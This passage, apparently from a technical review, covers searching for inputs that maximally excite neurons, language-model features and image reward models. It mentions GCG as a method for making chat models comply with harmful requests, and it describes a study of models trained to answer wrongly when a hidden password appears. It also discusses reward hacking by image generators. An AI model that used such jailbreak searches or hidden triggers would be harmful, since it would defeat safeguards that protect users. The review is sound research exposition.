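Testing images on animals is slow, so researchers sometimes test them on a second model instead. In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (2023), Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues compared gradient ascent with a search guided by a diffusion model of natural images. They used two kinds of model fitted to recordings of 1,244 neurons in macaque V4, one built on an adversarially trained ResNet50 and the other with features learned from the recordings alone. For 90 neurons, they optimized images on one set of models and scored them on a separately trained set of the same kind or the other kind.

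| Images made on | Images scored by | Gradient ascent | Diffusion guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet model | ResNet model | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Recordings-only model | ResNet model | 4.42 | 5.50 |
| Recordings-only model | Recordings-only model | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| ResNet model | Recordings-only model | 5.51 | 6.53 |

When tested on a different kind of model from the one used to make them, images from guided diffusion scored 19 to 24 percent higher than images from gradient ascent, but both lost much of their effect. On the ResNet model, diffusion images made on the other kind of model scored 47 percent as high as those made on a ResNet, compared with 39 percent for gradient ascent. On the recordings-only model, the figures were 62 percent for diffusion and 73 percent for gradient ascent. The diffusion prior raised scores on the other kind of model but didn't consistently reduce the share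 lost.

On the recordings-only model, the diffusion images scored 39 percent higher than the gradient ascent images, even when both were optimized and scored on the same kind of model. Restricting the search cannot raise the best achievable score, so gradient ascent must have stopped well short of that score or found images too specific to the set of networks it used. The diffusion prior made almost no difference on the ResNet model, possibly because adversarial training had already improved that model's gradients.

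These scores all came from models rather than real neurons. Both kinds of model learned from the same recordings, so they may share errors, as reward models trained on the same preferences do. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues write only that they expect the diffusion images to excite real neurons at least as well as images from gradient ascent. They also report generating the diffusion images 4.7 times faster, which matters when an experimenter has to find the same neurons again the next day.

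They did use some measured responses, from an earlier experiment in which monkeys saw 48 images optimized by gradient ascent on the ResNet model. The recordings-only model predicted these responses better than the ResNet model did. It was also 12 percent better at predicting responses in general, but the images may have exploited errors in the ResNet model that the recordings-only model didn't share.

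### Two priors for the same neuron

*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) compares priors on real neurons most directly. In each session, one neuron or small cluster of neurons in a macaque guided two searches at once. One search used the generator from the 2019 experiments, which tends to produce textures and loose shapes, and the other used BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of objects. The researchers alternated between images from the two searches so that drift in the recording or the animal's attention would affect both. Both searches used the same evolutionary algorithm, with step sizes tuned in advance on artificial networks.

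They counted a search as successful if it significantly raised the firing rate. The results depended on the area of the brain:

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In V1, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, the object generator's first images excited the neurons more than the texture generator's, but in V1 and V4 the texture search overtook the object search within a few generations. Among V4 sessions in which both searches succeeded, the texture images ended at 90 percent of the session's highest average response and the object images at 78 percent. In the inferotemporal cortex both ended at 82 percent, although the object search reached that level sooner. A more realistic prior therefore gave the search a better start but not a stronger final response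 in any of the three areas overall.

The likely reason is that making a generator more realistic makes it less flexible. BigGAN's images were much closer to photographs by the Fréchet inception distance (10, against 197 for the texture generator). Yet when the researchers used each generator to reproduce random photographs, the texture generator did so more faithfully, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the photograph showed. A choice of whole animals and vehicles is little help in optimizing an image for a V1 neuron that responds to a simple local pattern.

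In the inferotemporal cortex, texture and object images produced equal average responses, but the timing differed. Texture images produced the stronger response from 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and object images did from 110 milliseconds on. The score was the average firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds, so two images could get the same score through different responses.

In one session, the texture search produced a curved brown surface, and the object search produced a bird with a similar curve in its neck. The researchers take such shared details as evidence that the neurons respond to local features rather than whole objects. But across all sessions, two images evolved for the same neuron were only slightly more similar than images evolved for different neurons (0.414 versus 0.397 on one measure). The difference was statistically significant, but the generator probably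 accounts for most of what a viewer sees in any one picture.

In Wang and Ponce's tests on artificial networks, by contrast, the texture generator produced higher activations in every layer, including the last one, which classifies objects. A prior's performance on an artificial network therefore does not reliably predict its performance on a brain.

The two generators also differ in architecture, training and code length (4,096 numbers against 256), so even this experiment did not vary the search space alone. Wang and Ponce argue that if the texture generator were just easier to steer, it should have had the same advantage in every area. This is a good argument that the neurons' preferences matter, but it does not establish which property of the generator they respond to. And because both searches used the real neuron's response as the score, the experiment can't show whether a prior stops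 a search from gaming a fitted model.

In a mouse experiment, Walker and Sinz used one fitted network to select the Gabor patches, photographs and almost freely optimized pixel images that it predicted would most excite each neuron, then showed those images to the same neurons. The pixel search, which had the widest search space, produced the strongest measured responses in most neurons, the opposite of what severe proxy gaming would produce. But the pixel search had its own restrictions, and the mice never saw images made without them. Measuring the effect of those restrictions would require optimizing images on one model with and without them, using the same optimizer and number of steps, and showing both sets to the same neurons.

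## Finding text that activates a feature in a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Researchers can search for text that activates one part of the model, much as they do with images. But most of the methods that worked for images change pixels by small amounts, and a token can only be swapped for another token in the vocabulary.

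### Why text has no small steps

A pixel can change gradually from green to red, and every shade along the way is a valid color. Bäuerle and Wexler point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that nothing between the words "green" and "red" makes sense. Text also has no useful Fourier basis. Fourier coordinates suit photographs because neighboring pixels usually have similar values. Token numbers are positions in a list, and tokens 500 and 501 may have nothing in common, so a smooth wave of token numbers has no meaning.

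A language model first converts each token into a list of continuous values, called its embedding, which an optimizer can adjust as freely as pixels. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) did this for 924 neurons of the language model BERT. The optimized inputs activated the neurons to 42.5 on average, while the best word in BERT's vocabulary for each neuron reached only 1.3 on average.

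The optimized inputs were not close to any word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. By comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". Rounding to the nearest word doesn't help, because for 99.7 percent of the neurons the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most.

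Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words explain single neurons poorly, since words reach only about 3 percent of the possible activation. But the embeddings that produce higher activations may be the textual equivalent of an image full of static. In ordinary use, BERT receives only the embeddings of real tokens, so a neuron's response to an embedding far from all of them is weak evidence of how the neuron responds to text.

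Bäuerle and Wexler tried a compromise that optimizes a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually forces it toward a single token. For one neuron the best word was "hands", but its weight dropped too early, and the search was left with word fragments that hardly activated the neuron. In another case the word "for" produced a high activation but the words with the most similar embeddings did not, so gradient ascent had no slope to follow toward "for".

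### Sparse autoencoder latents

The unit under study is often not a neuron. Single neurons in language models tend to respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more features than it has neurons and spreads each feature over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate these features. As *SAGE* (2025) describes, it converts a list of activations x into a much longer list f, and then reconstructs x from f:

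f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂f + b₃

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of f, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. Each entry is called a latent, and its value is the activation that a search tries to raise. For Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, researchers have published autoencoders with 16,384 latents per layer. One latent in layer 25 responds to text about magnets.

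Latents correspond to single recognizable patterns more often than neurons do, even though the training objective rewards sparsity and has no term for readability. A search for text that activates a latent therefore starts with a relatively easy target.

### Proposing swaps with the gradient

Most recent methods keep real tokens throughout and replace one at a time. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, a ten-token text allows about 305,000 different single swaps, far too many to test at every step. Token-gradient search uses the gradient to shorten the list. Let E_a be the embedding of the current token at some position, E_b the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimated effect of the swap is

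g · (E_b − E_a)

One backward pass gives the gradient g for every position, and a matrix multiplication then ranks all the swaps. The search samples some swaps from the top of the ranking, runs the model on each changed text and keeps the text with the highest actual score.

That last check matters because the estimate assumes the slope is constant between two tokens. Suppose an embedding were a single number x, the current token were at 0, and the score were 2x − x². The slope at 0 is 2, so the estimated gain is 2 for a token at 1 and 6 for a token at 3. The score actually rises by 1 for the first token and falls by 3 for the second.

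Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in 2023 to find texts that make chat models comply with harmful requests. It works on any score that has a gradient, including a reward model's output.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the accuracy of the gradient estimate on 50 latents of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled swaps from the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked highest and recorded which ones raised the activation. Within this group, a higher rank barely improved the odds of success, although the top ranks supplied a disproportionate share of the total gain. They also sampled swaps from the language model's own next-token predictions, without using the gradient. Many of these raised the activation even though the gradient ranked them low.

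The gradient is still useful for guiding the search. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) searched for short texts that counteract three unwanted habits, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. When they replaced the gradient-guided swaps with random ones, the texts worked less well for all three habits in all three models.

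### Penalizing unlikely text

GCG usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a penalty for improbable text, much as others had penalized roughness in images. Their search maximizes

f(t) − λH(t)

where f(t) is the activation that text t produces and H(t) is its average cross-entropy,

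H(t) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to each of the n tokens, given the tokens before it. Predictable text has a low H. Perplexity is eᴴ, so a perplexity of 72 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 72 equally likely tokens.

The best λ differs from feature to feature, so Thompson and colleagues' method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), kept a population of eight texts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, EPO generated 32 variants of each text through token-gradient swaps. It then kept the variant with the highest total for each λ, whichever text that variant came from. After 300 rounds, the population traced the trade-off between activation and fluency.

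In one test, the score was the logit of "dog" as the next token minus the highest logit of any other token, in a model called Pythia-12B. The researchers banned tokens containing "dog", because the search otherwise tended to repeat the word. These are four of the texts it found:

| Logit difference | Perplexity | Text |
|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
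| 0.97 | 91 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
| 3.24 | 208 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 4.62 | 18,840 | canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\\> The |

At λ = 1, the third text has a total of 3.24 − 5.34 = −2.10 and the fourth has 4.62 − 9.84 = −5.22, so the more fluent third text scores higher. At λ = 0.1 the totals are 2.71 and 3.64, so the fourth text scores higher even though it is gibberish. Between the first and third texts, the logit difference rose by 4.82 while perplexity roughly tripled. Between the third and fourth, the logit difference rose by only another 1.38 while perplexity rose ninetyfold. For twelve-token excerpts from Pythia's training data, a perplexity of about 365 is two standard deviations above average on a logarithmic scale, so the third text is still within the ordinary range.

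The method also found inputs that a search through existing text would probably miss. One neuron responded to "for example" and "i.e.", and the method showed that it also responded to misspellings such as "exmaple" and unusual combinations such as "ie example". But the method's advantage over existing text came mostly from unusual inputs. When Thompson and colleagues targeted random directions in the model's activations and kept only texts with a cross-entropy below 6, scanning 100 million tokens of ordinary text worked slightly better than the method.

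### How a penalty can block the search

A fluency penalty can keep a search from finding the best text even when that text is fluent. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word that consists of two tokens. Suppose the current text has an activation of 2 and a cross-entropy of 4. Swapping in both tokens would raise the activation to 5 and leave the cross-entropy at 4, but swapping in only one would leave the activation at 2 and raise the cross-entropy to 6. With λ = 1, the total (activation minus cross-entropy) would go from −2 to −4 after the first swap and then to 1 after the second. A search that accepts only improvements would reject the first swap. Without the penalty, the first swap would leave the total unchanged.

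In 60 runs on the "example" neuron from different random starts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so the search often got stuck on text that activated the neuron much less than the best text did.

The fluency score is also a proxy that a search can game. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, applied the method to sparse autoencoder latents and found that many texts began with fragments such as "increa" and "maneu". The model gave these fragments a high probability as the first token, so the fluency penalty favored them. They fixed this by placing the usual opening of a chat before the text. They also tried to activate a latent for drug legalization and a latent for Wonder Woman on the same token. This worked only when they set the penalty very low, as one would expect, since almost no ordinary text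 combines the two.

The penalty also doesn't guarantee readable results. Saini and colleagues used the same objective, and their most effective texts were still often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent.

### Adding rewrites from other models

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) kept the penalty but used other models to suggest larger changes. In one variant of EPO, GPT-4o reads the current texts and their scores every 50 rounds and writes more natural versions. In another, every 15 rounds, the search freezes the tokens with the highest activation and some random ones, and a language model that can fill in gaps rewrites the rest. Ordinary token swaps then continue from the new texts.

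The benchmark contains 205 latents from two models. On the 102 from Gemma 2 2B, the GPT-4o variant reached a higher activation than plain EPO for 57 percent of latents (95 percent confidence interval 47 to 66), and the gap-filling variant did so for 60 percent (50.5 to 70), so the evidence for an improvement is modest. GPT-4o on its own, without a search that measures how the text affects the model, beat plain EPO for only 2.7 percent of latents, even though it received a description of each latent and examples of text that activated it.

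These comparisons count only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. In a separate check, human ratings of fluency correlated closely with cross-entropy (a rank correlation with a magnitude of 0.94). But the range is generous, since a cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100. It includes one of the "dog" texts, which has the characters ="{{ in the middle and a perplexity of 6,718.

In another task, the goal was to find a sentence that would change how a short story continued. In one story, experts judged a healthcare plan "sound", and the added sentence had to make the model predict "rash" instead. EPO produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which made the medical meaning of "rash" more likely. The researchers inspected 20 stories for such tricks. The most common was inserting the target word, which happened in 8 stories with EPO and 2 with the GPT-4o variant.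 This suggests that rewriting removed some of the proxy gaming, but the difference may also arise because GPT-4o wasn't given the target word, and 20 stories is a small sample.

Swapping single tokens has a limit unrelated to any penalty. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer questions wrongly whenever a password appeared, and then searched for the password. EPO found one-token passwords in about 5 percent of attempts and never found those of two or three tokens. Part of a password has no effect on the model, so finding one part doesn't guide the search toward the rest.

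### Four methods on 486 latents

In a larger comparison on Gemma 2 2B, Cardoso and colleagues tested GCG, EPO, BEAST, and their own method, ADAPT. They used 486 latents from six layers, including latents that respond to a single word and latents that respond to a broad topic. BEAST uses no gradient and builds a text from left to right by sampling likely next tokens from the language model and keeping the partial texts with the highest activation.

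ADAPT combines these approaches. It begins with a search like BEAST's that can also insert tokens in the middle of a text, then runs 25 rounds of swaps, each using the gradient or the model's own predictions with equal probability. ADAPT keeps three groups of texts apart so that minor variations of one text don't crowd out the rest. It also applies a fluency penalty, whose weight starts near zero and rises to at most 3 in later rounds.

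For each pair of methods, the table names the one that more often reached the higher activation, and gives the percentage of latents for which it did:

| Pair | More often higher | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT and BEAST | ADAPT | 84.0% |
| ADAPT and EPO | ADAPT | 78.6% |
| ADAPT and GCG | ADAPT | 70.4% |
| GCG and EPO | GCG | 63.2% |
| GCG and BEAST | GCG | 56.4% |
| BEAST and EPO | BEAST | 50.2% |

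ADAPT beat GCG for 70.4 percent of latents and matched or exceeded every other method in all six layers. GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones.

GCG also beat EPO here, whereas in *ContextBench* EPO beat GCG for 92 percent of latents. Differences in setup explain much of this disagreement. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when they scored the texts, and they gave GCG six independent texts and reported the best. Graham and colleagues ran GCG with one text at a time and discarded texts outside their fluency range, which removed most of GCG's. The ranking of these methods therefore depends heavily on how a study measures success and allocates computing time.

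### Testing whether fluency helps

Cardoso and colleagues distinguished two reasons for a fluency penalty. It might keep the search from getting stuck on gibberish that only weakly activates the feature, or it might make the results easier to interpret.

In one experiment, GCG ran with added penalties of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 on 50 latents, mostly hard ones from late layers. Stronger penalties lowered the activation across the whole set.

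For the second, three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged texts for 60 latents. For each latent, they saw an explanation, examples from a dataset and three texts in random order, one each from GCG, GCG with a penalty of 1, and ADAPT. They scored each text from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the examples). The penalty did not significantly change GCG's ratings, but ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than those from either version of GCG. For GCG without a penalty, activation correlated with rating at 0.645. The great majority of texts that activated a latent more than any example in the dataset were interpretable.

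The choice of latents may partly explain the correlation. The researchers added ten latents to the original 50 because the search had reached high activations on them, and widening the range this way can strengthen a correlation. Some latents, such as those that respond to one common word, may also be easier both to activate and to recognize. The rating scale is also biased toward patterns that people had already identified. It gives the top score only to texts that match known examples, so a text that revealed something new could score lower.

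Even so, the results differ from those for images. In Stable Diffusion, activations far above the normal range sometimes came with clear images and sometimes with noise. One likely reason for the difference is that the vocabulary already constrains the search strongly. Every candidate consists of tokens that people can mostly read one by one, so even a jumble can show a theme, whereas a patch of static has no readable parts. When Cardoso and colleagues used ADAPT to activate the magnet latent together with one for Marvel films, it produced a string of fragments containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. The search over BERT's embeddings, which lacked this constraint, raised activations more than thirtyfold and produced inputs that were not close to any word.

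The choice of unit probably matters as well. Thompson and colleagues searched for text that activated a raw neuron in an early layer of Pythia, and even the texts that activated it most pointed to unrelated things, including list numbers, words for components and the word "depending". High activation may go with readable text mainly for units that respond to a single pattern. Cardoso and colleagues tested only sparse autoencoder latents from one small model.

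### A prior in the proposals

A search can use a language model as a prior either to rank candidates, as a fluency penalty does, or to choose which candidates to try, which it then ranks by activation alone. In the two-token word example, a random swap has a 1 in 30,522 chance of picking the right second half from BERT's vocabulary. Once the first half is in place, a language model might give the second half a probability of 20 percent. Using that probability to propose swaps makes the word easier to reach, whereas a fluency penalty makes the search less likely to accept the first half.

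Several of these results fit the idea that a prior works better when it guides which candidates are proposed than when it is added as a penalty. The penalty lowered activation in GCG, but swaps based on the model's predictions led to improvements that the gradient had missed, and rewrites by other models seem to have helped EPO. Cardoso and colleagues also ran GCG from two starting points, a text that the model had written and a string of random tokens. The model-written start led to higher activation in 62 percent of configurations.

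That last result is weaker than it sounds. It compares only two starting texts, one written by a model and one random string, which the researchers had picked as the best and worst of six in an earlier run. If each of the 50 latents counts as one comparison, 62 percent is 31 out of 50, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. Runs from the same starting text also varied a lot, with a median spread of 20 percent of the highest activation in the dataset.

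ADAPT's success doesn't settle the question, because ADAPT combines a better starting point, two kinds of swap, separate groups and a late penalty, and Cardoso and colleagues did not remove these one by one. Their experiment with GCG applied the penalty from the first round, so a mild penalty applied late may still be useful. BEAST, which takes all its proposals from the language model, did worse than GCG overall. The gradient and the prior seem to work best together.

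Like a preconditioner, a prior in the proposals leaves the score unchanged, so the score does not stop a longer search from drifting into unreadable text. Saini and colleagues started searches from ordinary sentences and got both readable and unreadable results. One search began with "Let us evaluate this claim purely based on objective evidence" and ended with "Let's examine the process step by step". Another began with "Let's ensure absolute factual accuracy in the following statement" and ended with a string of fragments that starts "obviously Do not not be have", even though its objective included a fluency penalty.

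## Optimizing image generators against reward models

Developers often train text-to-image generators, or search among their outputs, to get pictures that score higher on a reward model. This is the use of reward models closest to feature visualization, because both maximize a network's score for an image. Several common rewards are built on CLIP, for which gradient ascent found high-scoring images that looked like noise. PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures. The Aesthetic Score is a small network that rates a picture from its CLIP features.

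### Weights, starting noise and sampling path

A diffusion model turns its starting noise, x_T, into a picture over T steps, and some samplers add a little fresh noise, z_t, at each step. For a given prompt, the image then depends only on these noises and the generator's weights θ:

x₀ = M(θ; x_T, z_T, …, z₁)

Changing the weights affects the pictures for every prompt. The new generator can produce pictures the original almost never would, so developers often add a KL penalty. With this penalty, the ideal result is the tilted distribution derived earlier.

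Developers can search over the starting noise without changing the generator's weights, but they must repeat the search for each picture. The search can reach only pictures that the generator makes from some starting noise. This limit is weaker than it seems, because the generator was trained to work with random noise and can behave quite differently on carefully chosen noise.

A search over the whole sampling path also adjusts the noise added at each step, so with T steps it has about T times as many numbers to adjust as a search over the starting noise alone. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) note in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* that a sampler without added noise corresponds to one particular choice of the noise at each step. The best reward over the whole path is therefore at least as high as the best over the starting noise alone. Gradient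 ascent over the whole path was also much faster in their tests. But the larger space contains every picture in the smaller one that games the reward, and probably many more.

### What training against each reward produces

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the weights of Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens. They used three rewards, one at a time: an object detector that checks for the things the prompt asks for, a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt, and HPS.

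Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colors, and objects matched the prompt less well. Training on the detector or the match judge produced plain scenes built around one object, with less realism and variety. None of the three rewards prevented structural errors such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. *GDRO* (2026) describes a similar problem with a reward for legible text, where the generator learned to make letters so large that they crowded out the rest of the picture.

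The generator's training keeps these pictures recognizable, so none of them look like static. Proxy gaming instead exaggerates features that raise the reward and introduces errors that don't lower it.

To test whether rewards notice structural errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but people had labeled one as flawed. The accuracy figures below count a tie as half correct:

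| Reward | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Match judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward (another preference model) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

HPS did little better than a coin toss, and the detector usually gave both pictures the same score.

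### Why combining rewards helps only partly

Training on HPS and the detector together gave steadier improvements than either alone. But HPS still dominated the training, and the pictures stayed oversaturated. The two rewards have little in common, but neither reliably penalizes structural errors such as a warped racket, so combining them could not correct those errors. Ensembles of language reward models failed in the same way when their members shared a bias.

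Another reason, given in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that some rewards predict people's preferences poorly. CLIP predicted people's choices between pictures only 60 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for a preference model called HP. Training on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised the CLIP score by 7.3 percent but lowered the HP score by 4.4 percent.

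The other reason is that prompts differ in how high a good picture can score. Suppose good pictures can reach 0.9 for one prompt but only 0.6 for another. Training that aims at 0.9 for both keeps pushing up the second prompt's score after its pictures stop improving, when only shortcuts can raise it further. Ba and colleagues blame the shared target, but changing it would make no difference, because in the loss they criticize the target is a constant that drops out of the gradient. The problem is that this loss keeps pushing the score up no matter how high it already is.

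Their own method sets the target for each prompt using pictures the generator has already made. They keep the pictures that no other picture equals or beats on every reward, and train the generator to bring its weaker pictures up to that level. They report that people preferred the results in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. The method also uses a vision-language model to detect and remove rewards that start to go wrong, so this preference may not be due entirely to the new targets.

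### Adding a reward for the missing property

Hong and colleagues added a reward for pictures without unrealistic artifacts, a property the other rewards ignored. This reward, ArtifactReward, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains such artifacts. They used an automatic procedure to improve the question's wording on about 200 labeled pictures. ArtifactReward was 80 percent accurate on the 202 pairs, though this may slightly overstate its accuracy if those pairs resemble the pictures used to tune it.

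They then trained generators with and without ArtifactReward, and GPT-4o rated the pictures on a benchmark called WISE. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro:

| Training reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
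| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Optimizing against HPS alone made the pictures prettier but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. Adding the detector raised both realism and faithfulness above their original levels, so this ensemble helped more than its remaining flaws suggest. ArtifactReward raised realism much further but made the pictures somewhat less attractive.

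In the 1-billion-parameter version, training on HPS alone improved all three ratings, including realism, which rose from 0.355 to 0.452. A generator that starts out weak can therefore improve overall while visibly gaming the proxy. Models produced all these ratings, as well as those on two other benchmarks. People labeled the 202 test pairs but did not rate the trained generators' pictures. GPT-4o and ArtifactReward could also share errors, because both are vision-language models.

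### Human votes on a combined reward

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, tested a combined reward with human votes. They trained a preference model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of two anonymous models. When they trained the 32-billion-parameter generator FLUX.2-dev against the preference model alone, the score kept rising while picture quality leveled off and then fell.

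They added a checklist of yes-or-no questions about what the prompt asked for, then another about unrequested additions, which applied only to prompts that left little room for invention. They measured how often a Gemini model preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original's, using the best of five checkpoints from each run:

| Reward | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|
| First checklist alone | 37% |
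| Preference model alone | 51% |
| Both | 59% |
| Both, with the second checklist | 64% |

The first checklist made the generator worse when used alone but improved it when combined with the preference model. This benefit is much larger than that of the language-model ensembles, probably because the checklist measures something the preference model mostly misses.

An audit of 205 failures found two recurring hacks: garbled text that nobody had requested, and photographic realism where the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. Ban and colleagues built a detector for each. The win rate was only 53 percent when they added the detectors' outputs to the reward, compared with 63 percent when they used the detectors as a veto.

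The veto applies to the preference score after subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. If a detector fires on a picture with a score of 1.5, the score becomes 0, while a score of −0.5 stays at −0.5. Passing the detectors adds nothing to a picture's score, so the generator earns no extra reward for learning to satisfy them. Still, the win rate with detectors was 63 percent, no better than the 64 percent without them. The detectors helped only when the researchers averaged the weights of the two trained generators, which raised the win rate to 66 percent.

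In blind votes on Arena, the final generator's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202, with margins of 14 and 13 points. On the usual rating scale, a 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60 percent of comparisons. Voters preferred the final generator, but the votes don't show whether they preferred the veto to the additive version. The votes came from the same website as the preference model's training data, so people elsewhere might respond differently.

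The preference model's training resembles transformation robustness. Ban and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, contrast and color of every training picture and added pixel noise, to make the model depend less on such details. They did not test this step separately. When they varied the amount of data, the final win rate rose from 54 percent with 10,000 votes to 64 percent with the full set.

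### Gradient ascent on the noise

Tang and colleagues' method, direct noise optimization, leaves the generator's weights unchanged and runs gradient ascent on all the noise used during sampling. In one example, where the prompt was "black duck" and the reward was the average brightness of the pixels, the duck was white after 50 steps.

Tang and colleagues trace such failures to noise that has become unlike anything random sampling would produce. The generator never trained on such noise, so it makes larger errors. They therefore penalize noise whose statistics look unlikely. They split the noise into pairs of numbers and check that the average pair is close to (0, 0) and that the covariance is close to that of independent numbers with variance 1. They repeat the check after shuffling the numbers, to catch more kinds of pattern.

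The penalty can detect changes too small to see in any single number. Suppose the search adds 0.07 to each of 16,384 random numbers. If the numbers are grouped into 8,192 pairs, the average pair is then about 0.1 away from (0, 0). The formula Tang and colleagues use puts the chance of a deviation this large at no more than 2·exp(−8192 · 0.1² / 4), or less than 3 in a billion.

With the penalty, brightness rose slightly more slowly, and the pictures scored higher for matching their prompts under CLIP and another image-text model. When the researchers optimized the Aesthetic Score, the penalty kept HPS and PickScore from falling. These checks are independent in that the search did not optimize those scores, but they still come from models, and the Aesthetic Score, HPS and PickScore all derive from CLIP.

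### Constraining the pictures instead of the noise

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that keeping the noise ordinary is not enough, because a small change in noise can produce a very different picture. They prove this for a simplified generator that multiplies a number by θ at each step and adds random noise with variance σ². If two starting values differ by d, the KL divergence between the resulting distributions is

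d² · θ²ᵀ(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ²ᵀ − 1))

After many steps the divergence is close to d²(θ² − 1)/(2σ²). With σ = 1 and d = 0.1, it is about 0.001 nats for θ = 1.1 and about 0.5 nats for θ = 10. Equally small changes in noise can therefore have very different effects in different generators.

The proof doesn't fully support the slogan. For any fixed θ, the divergence shrinks to zero as d does, so noise that is close enough does give similar distributions. But how close it must be depends on the generator, and nobody knows the constant for a real one.

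MIRA therefore penalizes an estimate of how far the distribution of images has moved. At each sampling step, the diffusion model computes the direction in which the current image becomes more probable. MIRA adds up the squared lengths of these directions, with weights that depend on the noise level, to get a total S. The loss is −r + β(S₀ − S), where r is the reward, S₀ is the total for the original noise, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

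This penalty is only a rough stand-in for KL divergence, since it can be negative and a KL divergence cannot. In the experiments, MIRA also optimized the noise at every step, so nothing was left random and each choice of noise gave a single picture. The KL divergence between two different pictures is infinite, so the penalty has to be judged by its results.

The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and prompts for 45 animals. MIRA's pictures hardly drifted from the original distribution by its own estimate, but MIRA had directly penalized high values of that estimate. A separate measure of distance from ordinary pictures was also lower for MIRA, at 0.063, than for direct noise optimization with its penalty switched on, at 0.281.

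Human ratings also support MIRA. In a study with 100 participants, MIRA won 80 percent of comparisons with direct noise optimization when both optimized the Aesthetic Score. On the larger generator SDXL, with HPS as the reward, it won 56 percent. On a fast version of SDXL, it won 63 percent against ReNO, another noise optimization method.

These comparisons are with methods that optimize the reward harder than MIRA does. The average Aesthetic Score was 5.37 for the original generator, 5.65 for MIRA and 9.04 for direct noise optimization. Generating 50 pictures and keeping the best reached 6.11, and took 1.6 minutes per picture instead of 5. MIRA may avoid proxy gaming largely by optimizing less. Stopping direct noise optimization at a score of 5.65 and asking people to compare its pictures with MIRA's would show how much the penalty itself contributes.

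GPT-4o preferred MIRA to the original generator 60 percent of the time and to the best of 50 62 percent of the time. The study with 100 participants did not make either comparison. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to avoid overly vibrant colors, extreme sharpening and unbalanced lighting, which favors a method that stays close to ordinary pictures. When they gave both methods the same computing time, MIRA's win rate over the best of 50 fell to 53 percent.

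### Freezing the fine part of the starting noise

Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Evolution Search*, return to the idea of separating broad patterns from fine ones. Fourier preconditioning changed only the path of a search, but their method removes most of the search space. It works as follows:

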